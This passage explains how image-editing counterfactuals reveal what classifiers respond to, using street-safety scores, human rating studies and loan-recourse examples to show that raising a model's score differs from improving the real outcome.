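Newer systems use diffusion editors instead of training a new generator for each classifier. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, by Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, a model that processes both images and text lists possible attributes, from broad ones such as a beard to narrow ones such as a goatee. The system edits a set of images for each broad attribute and keeps the attributes that change the classifier's average output most. It then tries narrower versions and combinations, and keeps them only if they have a larger effect.

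This makes the results easier to name, but the search can find only attributes on the list. It can also miss some of those, because the program measures how far the average output moves. If a useful attribute's effects on different images cancel out, the program would drop it without testing its narrower versions.

Kazimi and colleagues found that adding a collar to an animal made a classifier considerably more likely to label it a dog. They suggest that dogs wore collars more often than cats did in the training photographs. The edit correctly shows how the classifier behaves, but adding a collar does not change the animal's species. Lang and colleagues similarly warn that their edits change the classifier's output but may not change the correct label.

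### Fifty street scenes

Most people would notice the mistake about collars. Tang and Law's edits are harder to judge because a model's mistakes about what makes a street safe are much less obvious.

The researchers took ten scenes from each of five cities and had a language model propose five edits for each scene, 250 in total. An image editor made up to five attempts at each edit, and the researchers kept the first one that GPT-5.4 accepted. This produced 177 usable edits.

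In the other 73 cases, the final picture did not convincingly show the requested change. In 45, nothing visibly changed at the intended spot, and in 25, the editor altered other parts of the scene. One attempt to repaint a faded crosswalk added a new crosswalk in the foreground. An attempt to make shop windows more transparent turned them black. Only about 30% of the proposed lighting repairs succeeded.

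The safety score, out of 10, rose by an average of 0.366 points across the 177 edits, with individual changes ranging from −3.624 to +3.842.

| Edit | Number | Mean change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make shopfronts more transparent | 2 | +0.958 | 0.184 to 1.732 |
| Repaint crosswalks | 15 | +0.767 | 0.255 to 1.261 |
| Add greenery | 32 | +0.650 | 0.241 to 1.070 |
| Repair façades | 4 | +0.519 | 0.105 to 0.949 |
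| Repaint lane markings | 30 | +0.485 | 0.045 to 0.934 |
| Remove graffiti | 4 | +0.396 | 0.121 to 0.670 |
| Clean surfaces | 38 | +0.352 | 0.026 to 0.684 |
| Remove litter | 25 | +0.296 | −0.128 to 0.743 |
| Repair lighting | 8 | −0.232 | −0.598 to 0.173 |
| Trim trees | 14 | −0.245 | −0.952 to 0.446 |
| Remove signs | 5 | −0.631 | −1.294 to −0.151 |
| All edits | 177 | +0.366 | 0.199 to 0.537 |

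The intervals for the smallest groups are not very informative. Tang and Law calculated them by repeatedly resampling the observed changes, so with only two shopfront edits, the interval runs from one result to the other. The apparent harm from removing signs is based on five edits.

The results also varied between cities.

| City | Number of edits | Mean change in score | 95% confidence interval |
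|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago | 38 | +0.742 | 0.398 to 1.089 |
| San Francisco | 36 | +0.704 | 0.285 to 1.105 |
| Amsterdam | 40 | +0.400 | 0.073 to 0.764 |
| Singapore | 31 | −0.012 | −0.383 to 0.352 |
| Abuja | 32 | −0.136 | −0.441 to 0.141 |

The edits had no measurable effect in two of the five cities, which the overall average does not show. The reason is unclear, because the language model may have proposed different kinds of edits in different cities.

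Tang and Law shortlisted the 95 edits that raised the score by more than 0.1 points, and 40 of the 50 scenes have at least one shortlisted edit. The average change across all edits is better evidence than these counts that the edits tended to raise the score. It was 0.366 points, with a confidence interval well above zero. That interval implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. If the changes had followed a bell curve with that spread but averaged zero, about 82 edits would still have made the shortlist, and about 43 scenes would have had at least one.

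### Would people agree with the model?

The result for greenery supports the claim that adding greenery raises this model's predictions. It does not establish that people would judge the greener street safer, or that the street would actually be safer.

Tang and Law suspect that the model learned a simple rule that more green means safer. Its training data came from people who looked at pairs of street photographs and chose the one that seemed safer. Trimming trees can improve safety by letting people see further, but it lowered the model's score on average, which fits this rule. The interval for that change includes zero, though, so the evidence is weak. Tang and Law also suggest that the model may associate shop signs with busy streets, which would explain why removing signs lowered the score.

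If they are right about greenery, the edits correctly revealed a correlation that the model learned in training. In the invented city described earlier, green streets also tended to be clean. A model trained on residents' ratings could learn to give streets with trees higher scores even if the residents cared only about litter. Adding trees to a photograph would then raise the score. Because the confounding would be in the model rather than the analysis, better editing would not remove it. Elgendy and Mall score street photographs with models trained on the same collection of human choices, so their search may favour the same attributes.

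It is also unclear what kind of safety the score measures. Tang and Law mean safety from crime and disorder, but people usually repaint crosswalks to prevent traffic accidents. The large effect of crosswalks could mean that they are a real sign of how safe from crime a street feels, or that the model has a fault.

Tang and Law had not collected human ratings of their edited scenes, but they plan to show people pairs of pictures and ask which looks safer. In a similar earlier study, *From Broken Windows to Perceived Routine Activities*, Jiang, Mak and colleagues (2018) altered photographs of five alleys in Hong Kong to show 15 possible improvements. People rated all the improved alleys as safer than the originals. Cleaning the alleys or adding plants raised the ratings modestly, and giving people reasons to use the alleys raised them more.

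This supports the direction of Tang and Law's results for cleaning and greenery, at least in alleys. It also shows a weakness of their search. They left out structural changes and signs of social order because the image editor couldn't make them reliably. A search like this can miss the most effective improvement if the editor can't make it.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, ran a larger test in which they removed all pedestrians and vehicles from 720 street scenes in Dongguan, China. Forty people each rated 72 scenes before and after the edit, in sessions at least three days apart, without knowing they would see two versions of the same place. The average safety rating rose from 2.788 to 2.888 on a five-point scale.

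The change in safety was statistically significant for 104 scenes. Wei and colleagues used a lenient threshold because only a few people had rated each scene. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about 72 significant scenes, split evenly between rises and falls. But 82 of the 104 were rises, so there was probably a small real effect. Eleven raters found the emptier streets significantly safer overall, six found them less safe, and the other 23 showed no clear difference, so the average human judgement can hide opposite effects, just as an average edit effect can.

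The same edit lowered the average vibrancy rating from 2.928 to 2.561. A planner who searched only for a higher safety score would not see that drop.

These two studies show that people can judge edited streets, but they don't compare those judgements with a scoring model's response to the same pictures. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues) makes that comparison for photographs taken from cars. A classifier decided whether the car should stop or move, and an image editor changed one object at a time until the decision changed. Volunteers viewed the same series of pictures and marked where they thought the decision should change. With a DenseNet classifier, the model needed 5.22 edits on average and people needed 2.21. With the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, the model needed 2.19 and people needed 1.33.

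In one photograph, another car blocked the road. People said the driver could move once that car was removed, but DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, which had also removed a pavement and a building. The survey was small, and the pictures became less realistic with each edit, so DenseNet may have been responding to the editing faults. The comparison still shows that a model and a person can react quite differently to the same change.

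### Would the street be safer?

Even if people and the model agreed that a street looked safer, it might have as much crime as before. Jiang and colleagues note that people often avoid alleys they perceive as unsafe even when crime there is low. They also cite research that found more crime in neighbourhoods with short trees in front of or next to houses.

Elgendy and Mall describe a scoring model combined with an image editor as an "implicit digital twin", a less resource-intensive substitute for a detailed simulation of a city. But the score for a picture of a repaired street is predicted only from how the street looks, and doesn't account for who would use the street or how thieves would respond. Elgendy and Mall accept that they cannot directly observe whether their suggestions would work. They had language models, graduate students and planning experts judge whether the pictures looked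 realistic and fitted a city's policies, but a proposal can pass both tests and still fail to reduce crime.

Records of real outcomes give only partial evidence of whether a change that raises a score would also improve the real property. Suppose that on half of a city's streets, residents pick up litter and also watch for thieves. Those streets are clean and have two thefts a year each, while the others are littered and have six. A model that scores clean streets 5 and littered ones 3 would predict thefts perfectly. If the council then sent cleaners to the littered streets, their scores would rise to 5, but they would still have six thefts a year because nobody there was watching for thieves. The score would also stop predicting thefts, since streets with two thefts and streets with six would all score 5.

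The police could still have used the scores to decide where to patrol, because the scores correlated with thefts. But that correlation couldn't show how cleaning a street would affect thefts. Adjusting for how active the residents were wouldn't help, because no littered street in this city has active residents.

To test whether cleaning reduces theft, the council could choose half of the littered streets at random, clean only those, and count thefts in both groups for a year. If both groups still had six thefts per street, cleaning had no effect on theft, regardless of what the model predicted or how much safer residents felt.

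### Advice to people affected by a decision

The difference between changing a prediction and changing what it predicts also matters when people act on an explanation. *Recourse* is advice on what someone could change to get a better decision, such as how a rejected loan applicant could get approved.

Suppose 90% of a lender's past customers with a landline repaid their loans, compared with 70% of those without one. The difference arose because people with landlines had usually lived at the same address for years. A model trained on these records gives extra points for a landline. A rejected applicant who follows advice to install one may be approved, but her chance of repaying is still 70%. If she defaults, the advice has harmed both her and the lender. Paying off an existing debt might raise her score by the same amount and also leave her with more money for repayments.

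Editing the application form can't distinguish these two kinds of advice, because it measures only the change in score. The correlation between landlines and repayment in the lender's records can't distinguish them either. The lender needs evidence about what happens to repayment when people actually make the change.

The advice also has to be feasible. A search can exclude attributes that nobody can change, such as race, but it's harder to account for changes that cause other changes. An applicant may have to change jobs to earn £15,000 more, and the model may then lower her score because she is new to her employer. Editing only her income would overstate the benefit. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of a higher income together with the change of career it would require. The distance formula doesn't solve this, because it measures how much incomes vary between people,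 not how hard it would be for this applicant to raise hers.

Advice can also go out of date when the lender retrains its model. Suppose the original records covered 1,000 people with landlines and 1,000 without, and 500 similar to the second group install landlines to get approved. If 70% of them repay, the repayment rate for everyone with a landline falls to

(1,000 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.7) / 1,500 = 83%.

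The gap in repayment rates between people with and without landlines shrinks from 20 percentage points to 13, so a retrained model would probably give fewer points for a landline. Someone who installed one to raise their score under the old model could then be rejected by the new one. If the 500 had instead made a change that really raised their chance of repaying to 90%, the gap would have stayed at 20 points, and retraining would probably not have reduced the points for that change.
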